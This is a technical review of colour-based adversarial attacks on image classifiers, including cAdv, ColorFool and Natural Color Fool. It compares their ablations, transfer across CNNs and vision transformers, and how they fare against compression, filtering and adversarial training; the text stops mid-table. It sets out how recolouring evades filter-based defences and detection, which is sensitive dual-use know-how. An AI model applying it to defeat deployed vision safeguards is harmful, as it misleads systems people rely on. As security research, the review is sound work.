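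Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that their images look very natural, which may be due partly to the form of the single map and not only to the library. Pitié and Kokaram note that making the same kind of change in Photoshop would require combining six tools: levels, brightness and contrast, colour balance, hue and saturation, the channel mixer and the photo filter. These are all ordinary adjustments to a whole photograph, and some resemble a change of light, so a viewer who sees a street in a warm cast may attribute it to the time of day or the camera.

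The single map also prevents segmentation mistakes from leaving visible patches, as they do in ColorFool's images. Pixels that had the same colour before the attack have the same colour afterwards, so the attack cannot create a colour edge on an even surface. If the network assigns part of a face to the background, the weights in the mixture change slightly, but no seam appears.

The feature comes from the earlier recolouring program, which also applied one colour mapping to the whole picture. Afifi and colleagues called their work unfinished and planned to look for a more suitable way to transfer the colours.

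One remedy is to compute a separate mean, covariance and matrix within each mask, so that each region receives the average colour and spread drawn for it, as the paper's wording suggests. But this would bring back the seams and the problem with even surfaces. If a clear sky has a standard deviation of 1 in some channel and the drawn sky has one of 12, the attack would multiply the variation by 12, turning faint noise or compression blocks into blotches. The attack would need to limit this factor, or shift the colours without scaling their variation in regions that are almost uniform.

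### What the gradient steps and repeats add

To see how much each part of the search contributes, Yuan and colleagues removed the gradient adjustment, the repeats, or both, with Inception-v3 as the substitute. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on which Zhao and colleagues had tested their colour filter. The last column below is the average over the eight other networks they tried, five of them CNNs and three transformers:

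| Version | Trial images | Gradient steps | Inception-v3 | Average of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean error) | – | – | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| Repeats only | 500 | 0 | 66.1% | 38.5% |
| Gradient adjustment only | 50 | 15 | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Both | 500 | 150 | 83.8% | 46.8% |

On Inception-v3, 15 gradient steps raised the success rate by 18.9 percentage points, while 450 additional draws raised it by 14.5. The gradient steps are therefore much more efficient, even though each takes more computation than a trial image. Together they add 32.2 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, so they seem to help with different photographs or in different ways. The additional draws find a better starting point, and the gradient steps improve whatever point the search starts from.

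On the other networks, the two together add 12.5 points, so about three fifths of the improvement disappears. This is to be expected from a search that uses only one model's scores.

The researchers fixed the random seed and give no error bars. With 1,000 photographs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the main differences are far larger than that. The smallest difference in the table, between repeats alone and the gradient alone on the other networks, is less certain.

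Even the version called "neither" tries 50 recolourings and keeps the most harmful one. With a single random draw from the library, Inception-v3 misclassified only 27.3% of the photographs, a figure that includes those it got wrong without any attack.

The full attack failed on 16.2% of the photographs despite complete access to Inception-v3, compared with 0.2% for cAdv and 3.1% for Adversarial Colour Enhancement in the same experiments. Those two attacks can adjust far more than 12 numbers, and neither has to stay close to a target from a fixed list.

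### The limits of a fixed library

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using a discrete library is a limitation. Twenty distributions per class may be too few to represent all the colours objects can have, and they planned to replace the list with a continuous colour space.

How much this matters depends on the photograph. If it contains several large regions, 500 draws cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and the library is hardly the limiting factor. But in a close-up of a single object that fills the frame, there are only 20 possible targets. Each has about a 92% chance of appearing in 50 draws, so nearly every repeat will start from the same best target, and the gradient steps will then lead to the same result. The repeats take ten times the computation and gain almost nothing. The gradient adjustment can reach colours between the library's entries, but it cannot move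 the mean, so the average colour of the result is always one of the 20 in the library, apart from clipping.

A continuous prior could be, for example, a probability density fitted to all the palettes of a class, which would also reflect that blue skies are more common than red ones. An attacker could then use gradients to optimise the colours directly, with a penalty for improbable ones. Combined with a separate map for each region, this would be closer to the attack that the paper's wording describes.

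Research on natural-looking attacks has since taken other directions. The 2024 GLoFool attack treats regions separately, but it shifts their colours at random and has no colour library. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), which presents the colour-based attack AdvColor, describes Natural Color Fool's colours as more realistic than ColorFool's but calls both methods rather complicated because the attacker has to segment the picture first. In *SCA*, Sun and Pu (2022) proposed another segmentation-based colour attack in the same year as Natural Color Fool. They objected that existing unrestricted images were noticeable enough to make people suspicious.

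Other researchers get a natural look from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The Adversarial Content Attack of 2023 used one on still images, and *ReToMe-VA* applies the approach to video. *TRAIL* (2025) and *IDATA* (2026) also build on diffusion models and aim to transfer between models. In its review of earlier work, *TRAIL* describes attacks that alter colour and other visible features as highly effective in the white-box setting and poor in the black-box one. A diffusion model acts as a kind of continuous prior because it has learned what whole pictures look like, including which colours go together. But an attack that uses one can also alter textures and details, so its results don't isolate the effect of colour.

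*Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) also uses a colour prior that depends on the picture's content, but it attacks colorization networks instead of classifiers. It aims to stop people from colorizing pictures without permission by making small pixel changes that cause the network to choose colours that do not fit the content. The prior tells the method which colours to move away from. On the DDColor network, changes of about 4 levels out of 255 raised the paper's measure of ill-fitting colour from 1.25 to 2.30, averaged over 40 images with two random seeds each.

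The same experiments included a rival method that mainly removes colour from the output. On another network, DeOldify, it lowered the measure from 1.41 to 1.07, so the faded pictures counted as more natural than the ordinary colorized ones. If an attack on a classifier used a similar prior as a penalty, it might tend towards muted colours, which would look believable but make the label harder to change.

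## What the region rules and colour priors contribute

All four attacks have some idea of which colours look natural, but they use the content of the picture in very different ways:

| Attack | How it finds regions | What it preserves | Source of the colour prior | Where it recolours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Sorts pixels by colour into 8 clusters and ranks these by entropy | Lightness; hints also pull some clusters towards their original colours | A colorization network trained on 1.3 million photographs | Locally, around the hints |
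| ColorFool | Semantic segmentation | Lightness and the colours of people | Hand-written ranges for vegetation, water and sky | Separately in each kind of region |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | Does not look for regions in the tested version | Black, white and the order of values in each channel | The shape of the curve and a penalty for bending it | Whole image |
| Natural Color Fool | Semantic segmentation, used only to choose target colours | Nothing exactly | 3,000 colour distributions from real photographs | Whole image |

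Zhao and colleagues show the region-based version of Adversarial Colour Enhancement only in example pictures and do not measure what the regions add. For the other three attacks, the researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove or weaken one part of a method to test its effect. A region rule limits the attacker's options, so it should lower the success rate but make the images more believable. The ablations measure the effect on success rate much better than the effect on believability.

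### ColorFool without its region rules

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with a version that has no colour rules for any region. These are the success rates on the network that each attack queried:

| Photographs | ResNet50, no rules | ResNet50, rules | ResNet18, no rules | ResNet18, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.8% | 91.7% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Private-Places365 | 96.3% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
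| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 97.1% |

On ImageNet with ResNet50, the rules lowered the attack's success rate by 3.1 percentage points, which is more than chance would explain in a set of 3,000 photographs. They barely lowered it on pictures of places. On CIFAR-10, the rules raised the success rate by nearly 2 points over 10,000 images.

It seems odd that a restriction should help. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the segmentation network probably mislabels many patches. If it marks part of a truck as a person, ColorFool leaves that patch unchanged while recolouring the rest, which gives the truck a new colour edge that may change the classifier's prediction. A version that shifts the whole image by the same amount cannot create such an edge. If this explanation is right, the CIFAR-10 result reflects segmentation errors more than any benefit of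 natural colours.

The ImageNet average also combines different kinds of photographs, from those on which the rules change nothing to those in which a protected person fills the frame. Success rates broken down by how much of each picture the rules cover would be more informative. ColorFool keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of trials, so the rules may also lead to more queries and stronger colours on the remaining regions, neither of which the success rate measures.

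There is less evidence for the benefit of the rules. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the colours produced without them as unrealistic and show examples, but the versions with and without rules get almost identical NIMA scores. Either the rules have little effect on how a typical picture looks, or NIMA scores do not reflect the kind of unnatural colour the rules prevent.

### How cAdv changes with more hints

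cAdv places 50 hints in the k clusters with the lowest entropy, where the colorization network is most certain of the colour. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports results for four values of k, all for images made on ResNet50:

| Clusters that receive hints | ResNet50 | ResNet50 after JPEG compression | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 52.33% | 12.06% |
| 2 | 99.89% | 46.61% | 17.39% |
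| 4 | 99.83% | 42.61% | 14.13% |
| 8 | 99.81% | 38.22% | 6.52% |

Spreading the hints over more clusters hardly affects success on ResNet50 itself. But after JPEG compression at quality 75, the success rate is 14 points lower with eight clusters than with one. It is also 5 to 13 points lower under five other filters, which smooth the image or reduce its number of colour levels. On ResNet152, which the attacker did not use, success does not rise or fall steadily with the number of clusters, and two clusters work best.

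A likely reason for the losses after filtering is that the colours change less. The average colour change falls by 40% from two clusters to eight, and a smaller change leaves less margin when a filter disturbs the image. In exchange, the images become slightly harder for people to tell from the originals.

These results do not show whether entropy is a good way to choose regions. There are only eight clusters, so at k = 8 every cluster is eligible for hints and the ranking has no effect. That version is in practice cAdv without its region rule, and viewers found it as realistic as the default, which uses four clusters. Going from one cluster to eight also changes both which colours the hints protect and how widely the hints are spread over the picture. A better test would put the same 50 hints in the four clusters with the *highest* entropy, or in four chosen at random. If the images looked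 just as natural, the entropy calculation would be unnecessary.

More hints generally bring the picture closer to its original colours, and going from 25 hints to 100 lowers the attack's success rate on ResNet50 only from 99.78% to 99.44%. With 500 hints, however, Bhattad and colleagues often got unrealistic colours. They explain that the optimisation becomes harder because it has to match hundreds of original colours and reach the target label at the same time.

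### What Natural Color Fool's library adds

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of classes in the colour library from 0 to 150, with Inception-v3 as the substitute model. VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% of clean images, 18.6% of adversarial images made with an empty library, and about 57.6% of those made with the full library. Most of the gain came from the first 30 classes.

The empty library is a weak baseline for testing a colour prior. Without library colours, the attack starts from the unaltered photograph and can only make small gradient adjustments to the colour matrix. The test therefore compares large natural colour changes with hardly any change, when a comparison with equally large *unnatural* changes would be more interesting. The prior in ColorFool only limits what the attacker may do, but the prior in Natural Color Fool also provides the changes, so removing it takes away most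 of the attack.

This may also explain why 30 classes are nearly enough. Regions whose class is missing from the library keep their original colours in the target, so each new class lets the attack change more of the picture. If the researchers added classes in ADE20K's usual order, which starts with those that cover the most area, the first 30 would include walls, buildings, sky, trees and roads, and the other 120 would add fairly little area.

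A second ablation separates the library's colours from the search for harmful ones. Yuan and colleagues compared a single random draw with the most harmful of 50, as judged by Inception-v3, without gradient steps or repeats:

| Version | Inception-v3 | Average of eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| One random draw | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Most harmful of 50 draws | 51.6% | 34.3% |

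On Inception-v3, a random draw adds 8 points to the clean error and selection adds another 24. On the other networks, the random draw adds 15 points and selection adds 8. So about two thirds of the gain on unseen networks comes from random recolouring, without any feedback from a substitute. That is a large effect for colours taken from real photographs, but the single colour map can also put them in the wrong places, so some of these errors may be due to unnatural colouring, such as an orange lawn.

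The third ablation replaces the segmentation network. With ResNet-18 as the substitute classifier, the images fooled VGG-19 72.1% of the time when Swin-T found the regions, 69.1% with OCRNet and 68.0% with DeepLabv3+. The largest gap between segmentation networks was 6.1 points, on DenseNet121. Swin-T was usually best, but on ViT-S, a transformer, OCRNet led by 56.5% to 53.0%.

This is not a ranking of mask quality, because the masks only determine which library entries the attack can draw and how much weight each gets. If the segmentation network mistakes a lawn for a carpet, the attack uses carpet colours, which may fool the classifier more often because they are wrong for grass. One could test what segmentation contributes by assigning classes to regions at random and checking whether the success rate and the look of the images change. If they barely changed, identifying what the picture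 shows would contribute little to the attack.

### Wrong masks and missing rules

The ablations count fooled classifiers and do not show how often a region ends up with colours that don't suit it. The evidence for such failures varies a good deal:

| Failure | Attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strange colours on objects that have no rule | ColorFool | Zhao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues saw it in images, without counting |
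| Visible errors where the mask is wrong | ColorFool | Zhao and colleagues saw it in images, without counting |
| Local stains of colour | cAdv | Zhao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues saw it in images, without counting |
| Odd colours on skin outside the person mask | ColorFool | Reasoned from the method |
| Natural colours in the wrong region | Natural Color Fool | Reasoned from the method |
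| A change in the correct label | All four | Reasoned from the method |

The observers in the first three rows were presenting their own attacks, and none reports having judged the pictures blind to which attack had made them. Their remarks show that the failures happen, but not how often.

Standard accuracy figures for segmentation are a poor guide to how often ColorFool leaves a visible mark, because a mask can be very accurate overall and still spoil a picture. Suppose a person fills a rectangle 200 pixels wide and 600 high in a photograph of 1,000 by 750 pixels, and the mask stops 4 pixels short of the outline on every side. The mask misses 6,336 pixels, which is 0.8% of the picture, so its accuracy is over 99%. But those pixels form a continuous rim around the person, and if the background turns green, the rim becomes a green halo. The same number of errors scattered over a hedge would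 be almost invisible.

The segmentation network may also miss skin. It was trained on pictures of whole scenes, and may not recognise a hand holding a phone in close-up as part of a person. A face on a poster is harder still, because the network could correctly label it as part of the poster, and ColorFool could then turn it blue. It would be easy to measure how often the network misses skin by running it on photographs in which people have outlined all the skin.

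ColorFool has no colour rule for bananas, road signs or parrots, so even a perfect mask would not protect them from unrealistic recolouring. ADE20K has classes for food, signboards and traffic lights, so the designers could have added rules for these. But a rule for "food" has to allow the colours of tomatoes, lemons and lettuce, so it would still permit a red banana. Useful rules would need much finer classes than a scene-segmentation network provides. They would also leave the attacker less to recolour, so they might reduce the attack's success rate by well over the 3 points measured on ImageNet for the present rules.

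Zhao and colleagues give some indication that viewers care whether colours suit the content. They asked people which of two recoloured images was more acceptable, and looked at example pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. In these, their own whole-image filter lost to cAdv when it gave objects unnatural colours, and won when its colours happened to suit the objects. This is an interpretation of selected examples, but it fits the idea that a filter without regions works well on some photographs and badly on others.

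### When recolouring changes the correct label

The success rates are valid only if the original label is still right after the attack. It clearly is for a car on a blue road, but in some other pictures colour is part of what the label means, so recolouring can make the label wrong.

Colour helps distinguish some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include lemon and orange, several kinds of fox and wolf, dozens of birds, and the Granny Smith, a green apple. Suppose an attack turns the flesh and rind of a lemon slice orange, and the classifier changes its answer from "lemon" to "orange". Most people who saw only the new picture would probably agree with it. Although the photographed object was a lemon, the image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it misleads people as well as the classifier.

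In other cases, neither the original label nor the classifier's new prediction is correct after recolouring. A Granny Smith that turns red is no longer recognisable as a Granny Smith, but if the classifier predicts "pomegranate", that is also wrong, and ImageNet has no class for red apples in general.

Colour does not always determine the correct label, even for living things. The maples that Fröhlich and colleagues turned green were still maples, because maple leaves are green for much of the year and their shape identifies the tree, so a classifier that labels them oaks is wrong. A useful test of whether recolouring has changed the correct label is whether a knowledgeable person would give the recoloured picture a different name.

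The risk also depends on whether the attack preserves lightness. ImageNet includes both the great egret, which is white, and the little blue heron, which is dark slate blue. cAdv and ColorFool keep lightness fixed, apart from clipping, so they can make the egret pale blue but not nearly as dark as the heron. For the same reason, they cannot turn a polar bear into a black bear. Adversarial Colour Enhancement and Natural Color Fool can change lightness, so they have more scope to turn one species into another. Fixing lightness does not prevent such changes when two classes differ mainly in hue, as red and green apples do.

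Whether the attacker targets a specific wrong label also matters. Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on ten very different classes, including tarantula, umbrella, pretzel and photocopier, and always targeted a specific wrong class. No change of colour turns a tarantula into a photocopier, so this objection does not apply to their white-box success rates. The ImageNet tests of the other three attacks accept any new label. Such attacks often end at the label the classifier had originally ranked second, which may well be a similar species, so these results are more open to the objection.

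Whether a colour change matters depends on the task as much as on the object. The colour of the lamp is irrelevant to a classifier that only has to label an image "traffic light". For software that has to read the signal, turning red into green changes much of the evidence for the correct answer, although the position of the lit lamp still indicates red. Recolouring can also change which caption is correct, since a caption that mentions a blue umbrella is accurate once an attack has turned a red umbrella blue.

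The papers on the four attacks don't measure how common this is. In the cAdv study, people judged which of two images was real, and Zhao and colleagues asked people which was more acceptable to share. Someone can find a picture of an orange realistic without knowing that it used to be a lemon. To check the labels, researchers would have to show people only the recoloured picture, offer the old label, the new label and "neither", and count only the images that people give the old label. Fazlija and colleagues build a similar requirement into their method. If an attack changed the classifier's label on 90% of photographs, and people agreed with the new label on a tenth of those, the classifier would be wrong on at most 81% of the photographs.

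An easier first step is to list the old and new labels for each successful attack and count the pairs that differ mainly in colour. If there are only a few, the problem is small. It may well be small on ImageNet, where most classes differ in shape, and much larger in a collection of birds, butterflies or fruit.

### Measuring whether a colour suits its region

*Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, the July 2026 paper on preventing unwanted colorization, uses a score that could test for some of these failures. The score measures how far each pixel's colour is from the usual colours of the thing it shows, and does not need the original colours.

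The method first builds a colour prior for each kind of thing. One network suggests labels for the photographs in ImageNet's training set, and another produces a mask of the area each label refers to. After discarding doubtful masks, the program collects the a and b values inside the rest and fits a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to them. Each Gaussian has its own centre and spread, so a label such as "apple" can have one for reds and another for greens. The paper has priors for 3,032 labels, compared with four kinds of region in ColorFool and 150 classes in ADE20K.

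The score for a pixel is:

ln(1 + D) + λ × H

D is the squared distance from the pixel's colour to the clouds, measured in units of each cloud's spread. If there are several clouds, D is an average weighted towards those most likely to have produced the colour. H measures how far the pixel's hue is from that of the nearest cloud centre. It grows with the angle between their directions from grey, reaches its maximum of 1 at 90 degrees, and counts for less when the pixel is nearly grey. λ sets the weight of the second term.

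As an example, suppose the prior for grass has a single cloud centred on a = −25 and b = 30, with a standard deviation of 8 in each channel. With λ = 1, three pixels would score as follows:

| Pixel | a, b | D | ln(1 + D) | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grass | −20, 35 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Very vivid green | −57, 55 | 25.8 | 3.29 | 0.07 | 3.36 |
| Pink | 30, 5 | 57.0 | 4.06 | 1.00 | 5.06 |

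ColorFool's rule for vegetation allows the vivid green, which is roughly the grass colour from the earlier example, but by the score it is far from ordinary grass. The score could therefore detect colours that are too strong as well as those of the wrong hue, including on bananas and parrots.

The paper averages its score over all labelled pixels, which would be a problem for measuring an attack on a classifier because a small region hardly counts. If 98% of a picture scores 0.69 and a green face covering the other 2% scores 5.06, the average is 0.78, only 0.09 above the score for the rest of the picture. Ordinary colorized pictures in the paper average between 1.25 and 1.41, depending on the network that coloured them, so a rise of 0.09 would be easy to miss. The paper also gives scores for separate regions, which would be far more useful here. A researcher could score every region before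 and after an attack and report the one that worsened most.

The program would also need reliable masks, and recolouring can interfere with them. Zhao and colleagues used their colour filter to attack four segmentation networks and measured the damage with mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined area. Mean IoU fell to between 28% and 45% of its original value on the network under attack, and to between 44% and 77% on the others. An attack on a classifier would probably harm a segmentation network less, but computing the masks from the original photograph and reusing them for the altered one is still safer. *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* similarly computes the masks once per image and keeps them.

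Even with good masks, the score misses some errors. It uses only a and b, so it would not fall if Natural Color Fool made a face much too dark. It treats each pixel separately, so it does not penalise a midday lawn under a sunset sky. It also does not measure whether the correct label has changed. If the program labels a Granny Smith simply "apple", a change from green to red scores well, because red is a natural colour for an apple. A recolouring that convincingly imitates another variety or species would get a good score and still make the original label wrong.

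The score has not yet been checked against human judgement, which was left to future work. Before using it to compare the four attacks, researchers would need to ask people to rate individual regions, including skin, skies and fruit, and find the score at which a colour begins to look wrong. That score may differ between regions, since people are likely to notice a slightly green face sooner than a slightly green wall.

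## How the attacks transfer and fare against defences

The papers that introduced the attacks measured transfer on different networks and photographs. Yuan and colleagues ran all the attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, which makes the results easier to compare.

### One test for all the attacks

For the results below, they made the images on ResNet-18. Each figure is the percentage of images that the network labelled wrongly:

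| | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 16.1 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Hue-saturation | 93.4 | 46.9 | 31.3 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 99.4 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
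| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

Natural Color Fool transfers best to every network here, usually by a wide margin. The clean error in the top row matters when comparing the lower scores. ColorFool reaches about 28% on both VGG-19 and Inception-v3, but VGG-19 misclassifies 11.4% of the unaltered photographs and Inception-v3 19.2%. ColorFool therefore adds 16.4 percentage points on VGG-19, but only 8.9 on Inception-v3 and 3.4 on DeiT-S.

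Subtracting the clean error rate from the error rate under attack slightly understates the attack's effect, because recolouring can also correct mistakes. Adversarial Colour Enhancement raises VGG-19's errors from 114 to 260 in 1,000 photographs. If all 114 original errors remain, the attack has caused 146 new errors among the 886 photographs that VGG-19 had classified correctly, or 16.5%. If it has corrected some of the original errors, it must have caused more than 146 new ones.

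The researchers who ran this test also designed the winning attack, Natural Color Fool. They used the other attacks' default settings, but chose the number of repeats for their own after trying several values on some of the networks used in the test. By default, ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack stop at the first image that fools the substitute, while Natural Color Fool finishes its search and keeps the image that fools it by the widest margin. Some of Natural Color Fool's lead may come from this difference rather than from its colours. Running every attack to the same margin on the substitute would show how much.

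There is little sign that Yuan and colleagues ran the rival attacks badly. They found that 22.9% of the images ColorFool made to attack ResNet-18 also fooled ResNet-50. ColorFool's own paper gives 22.3% for the same networks, though it used different photographs and a slightly different count. For the hue-saturation attack, Yuan and colleagues found 37.0% and the ColorFool paper gives 42.2%.

### The choice of substitute

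The ranking below Natural Color Fool depends on the substitute. These are averages over the seven networks that served as targets for both ResNet-18 and Inception-v3:

| | Made on ResNet-18 | Made on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Hue-saturation | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| cAdv | 40.4% | 24.0% |
| ColorFool | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 20.6% | 18.9% |
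| Natural Color Fool | 58.3% | 45.2% |

cAdv is well ahead of ColorFool with ResNet-18 as the substitute and behind it with Inception-v3. A likely reason is that cAdv follows the substitute's gradients, so its colours partly fit that one network, and Inception-v3 is built rather differently from most of the targets. ReColorAdv, another gradient-based colour attack in the same test, falls from 34.0% to 17.7%. The hue-saturation attack uses no gradients and hardly changes. ColorFool even improves, perhaps because Inception-v3 is harder to fool with random colours, so the search runs longer and ends with stronger ones.

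The hue-saturation attack does surprisingly well for a method that uses no information about which colours suit which objects. It even transfers better than a version of Natural Color Fool without gradient steps or repeats (about 40% against 34% over eight networks, with Inception-v3 as the substitute). Colours from real photographs are evidently not enough for good transfer, and much of Natural Color Fool's advantage comes from its longer search.

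An attacker can combine several substitute models. When Yuan and colleagues combined the scores of ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, Natural Color Fool's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 66.7% with the best single substitute to 71.6%. On DeiT-S it rose from 32.8% to 37.0%.

### Vision transformers

Images made on a CNN transfer unevenly to vision transformers, which instead cut the picture into patches and repeatedly relate each patch to the others. ViT-S and DeiT-S have almost the same structure, yet ColorFool's images fool ViT-S 35.5% of the time and DeiT-S 9.2%. The difference probably comes from training. DeiT's training used strong random distortions of the pictures, including their colours, and Hosseini and Poovendran had found that training a CNN on colour-shifted pictures made it much harder to fool.

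Yuan and colleagues also used two transformers as substitutes. Images that Natural Color Fool made on ViT-S fooled ViT-B, a larger network of the same design, 62.7% of the time, but fooled Swin-T, another kind of transformer, only 20.4% of the time. ColorFool's images fooled Swin-T 7.6% of the time, slightly above its 5.0% error rate on clean images. With either substitute, cAdv fooled DeiT-S more often than Natural Color Fool did.

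Attack images made on transformers transferred better to three CNNs. The CNNs' average error was 59.8% with Natural Color Fool, 48.3% with the hue-saturation attack, 36.8% with cAdv, 35.1% with ColorFool and 27.3% with Adversarial Colour Enhancement, compared with about 13% on clean images.

The researchers suggest that transfer between transformers is weak because their attack uses only the final layer's summary of the picture, but they did not test this by using the summaries from earlier layers. The greater accuracy of DeiT-S and Swin-T cannot fully explain their resistance, because ResNet-50 is nearly as accurate on these photographs and was fooled far more often.

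### How wrong the new labels are

An ordinary success rate counts a dog labelled as another breed the same as a dog labelled as a truck. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food, and counted a success only when the new label fell in a different group. Under this stricter criterion, ColorFool's success rate dropped from 91.7% to 40.0% on ResNet50, and from 34.6% to 17.0% when images made on ResNet50 were shown to ResNet18. Of 390 dog images, 317 were classified as another breed of dog.

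The correct label also tends to stay near the top of the ranking. ResNet50 ranked the correct label first for only 16.0% of ColorFool's images, but ranked it in the top five for 87.2%, compared with 90.6% for the originals. This is expected, because the search stops as soon as any other label ranks first. The attack would therefore hardly affect a system that shows its user five suggestions.

Two of the three researchers had also designed ColorFool. They were presenting a new attack that targets labels in other groups, so they had a reason to choose a measure on which the older attacks do badly. Still, the measure is sensible, and the hue-saturation attack and several pixel-bounded attacks lost about as much.

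### Why compression removes noise more easily than colour

Many defences process an image before the classifier receives it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Most discard fine detail. JPEG compression, for example, splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for the finest patterns than for the flat tone.

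At JPEG quality 75, with the usual settings, the rounding steps for brightness are 8 for the flat tone and 50 for the finest pattern. If an attacker makes an even grey patch 2 levels lighter, the strength of the flat tone rises by 16, exactly two steps, so the change survives. If the attacker instead adds a checkerboard that alternates between 2 levels up and 2 levels down, the finest pattern gets a strength of about 13, which rounds to zero, so the checkerboard disappears.

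A recolouring that shifts a whole sky or wall is hard to filter out. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes an isolated odd pixel but keeps a shift that all the neighbours share. Reducing each channel to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, 17 levels apart, which often erases a change of 3 levels but not one of 60.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measured how often images made on ResNet50 still misled it after filtering:

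| Attack | No filter | 4 bits per channel | 2 × 2 median | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| SparseFool | 99.0% | 34.6% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| One-step gradient attack | 85.0% | 83.0% | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| Hue-saturation | 89.0% | 71.6% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 61.8% | 54.6% | 60.6% |

DeepFool, which looks for the smallest total change that alters the label, and SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels, both lose most of their effect. The two colour attacks keep most of theirs. The one-step gradient attack, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, keeps even more, although its changes are fine noise, so the size of a change evidently matters as well as its smoothness. DeepFool may do badly partly because it stops just past the point where the label changes, so almost any disturbance can restore the original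 label.

The cAdv results are similarly mixed. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, the default version of cAdv still misled ResNet50 42.6% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with 12.7% for an iterative pixel-bounded attack. With a 3 × 3 median filter, the rates were 40.8% for cAdv and 21.6% for the pixel-bounded attack. With a 2 × 2 median filter, both attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time. After a reduction to 5 bits, the pixel-bounded attack succeeded more often, at 86.7% compared with 69.7% for cAdv.

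Filters can also help detect an attack. The defender runs the classifier on the image before and after filtering and adds up how much each class's probability changes. If "beach" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "desert" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the total is 1.4. The defender flags any image whose total exceeds a threshold, set so that a filter flags 5% of clean training images. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this on pictures of places, using compression, median filtering and bit reduction together. The combination caught 99% of DeepFool's images and 95% of those from the iterative pixel-bounded attack, but only 27% from the hue-saturation attack and 25% from ColorFool. Still, a ColorFool image was probably more likely to be flagged than a clean one, so an attacker who submits many images would eventually attract attention.

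### When a defence seems to help the attacker

Yuan and colleagues found that some filters raised the success rate of transferred images. They made these images on Inception-v3 and showed them to VGG-19. ComDefend is a compression network, and NRP is a network that its designers trained to remove adversarial changes. Again, the figures are percentages of wrong labels:

| | No defence | JPEG | ComDefend | NRP | Greyscale |
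|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.4 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| Hue-saturation | 45.8 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 33.6 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 27.8 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 24.1 | 31.2 | 47.4 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 37.9 |

JPEG compression has little effect on Natural Color Fool. It raises the attack's success rate by 4.9 points, but it also raises the error on unaltered photographs by 6.0. The attack therefore adds 45.2 points to the clean error with compression, compared with 46.3 without it. ComDefend gives almost the same result, with 45.3 added points. The researchers suggest that the filters damage details the classifier relies on, such as an egret's feathers, and the rise in clean error fits this explanation.

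ColorFool against ComDefend is an exception. The attack adds 20.4 points without the defence and 37.6 with it. ComDefend was designed to clean ordinary photographs, so it may handle ColorFool's vivid colours badly.

The attacks succeeded less often against two other defences. One resizes and pads the image at random, and the other uses a denoising network guided by the classifier's internal features. Natural Color Fool had success rates of 26.0% and 23.5% against them, and ColorFool 8.9% and 7.5%. But both defences came with their designers' own classifiers, which mislabelled only 2.4% and 2.0% of the unaltered photographs. Without results for those classifiers undefended, we can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the defences.

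### Searching against the defended model

Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier itself more resistant by adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to its training data. Against this defence, ColorFool succeeded 99.9% of the time and cAdv 12.5%. The tests differed mainly in the access each attacker had.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran ColorFool's search on the defended model itself, a ResNet110 for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. They combined adversarial training with a loss that pushes the network's internal features for different classes apart. The attack could therefore keep trying colours until the defended network changed its answer. The table gives success rates for attacks run directly on each version of the network:

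| Training of ResNet110 | Iterative pixel-bounded attack | Hue-saturation | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
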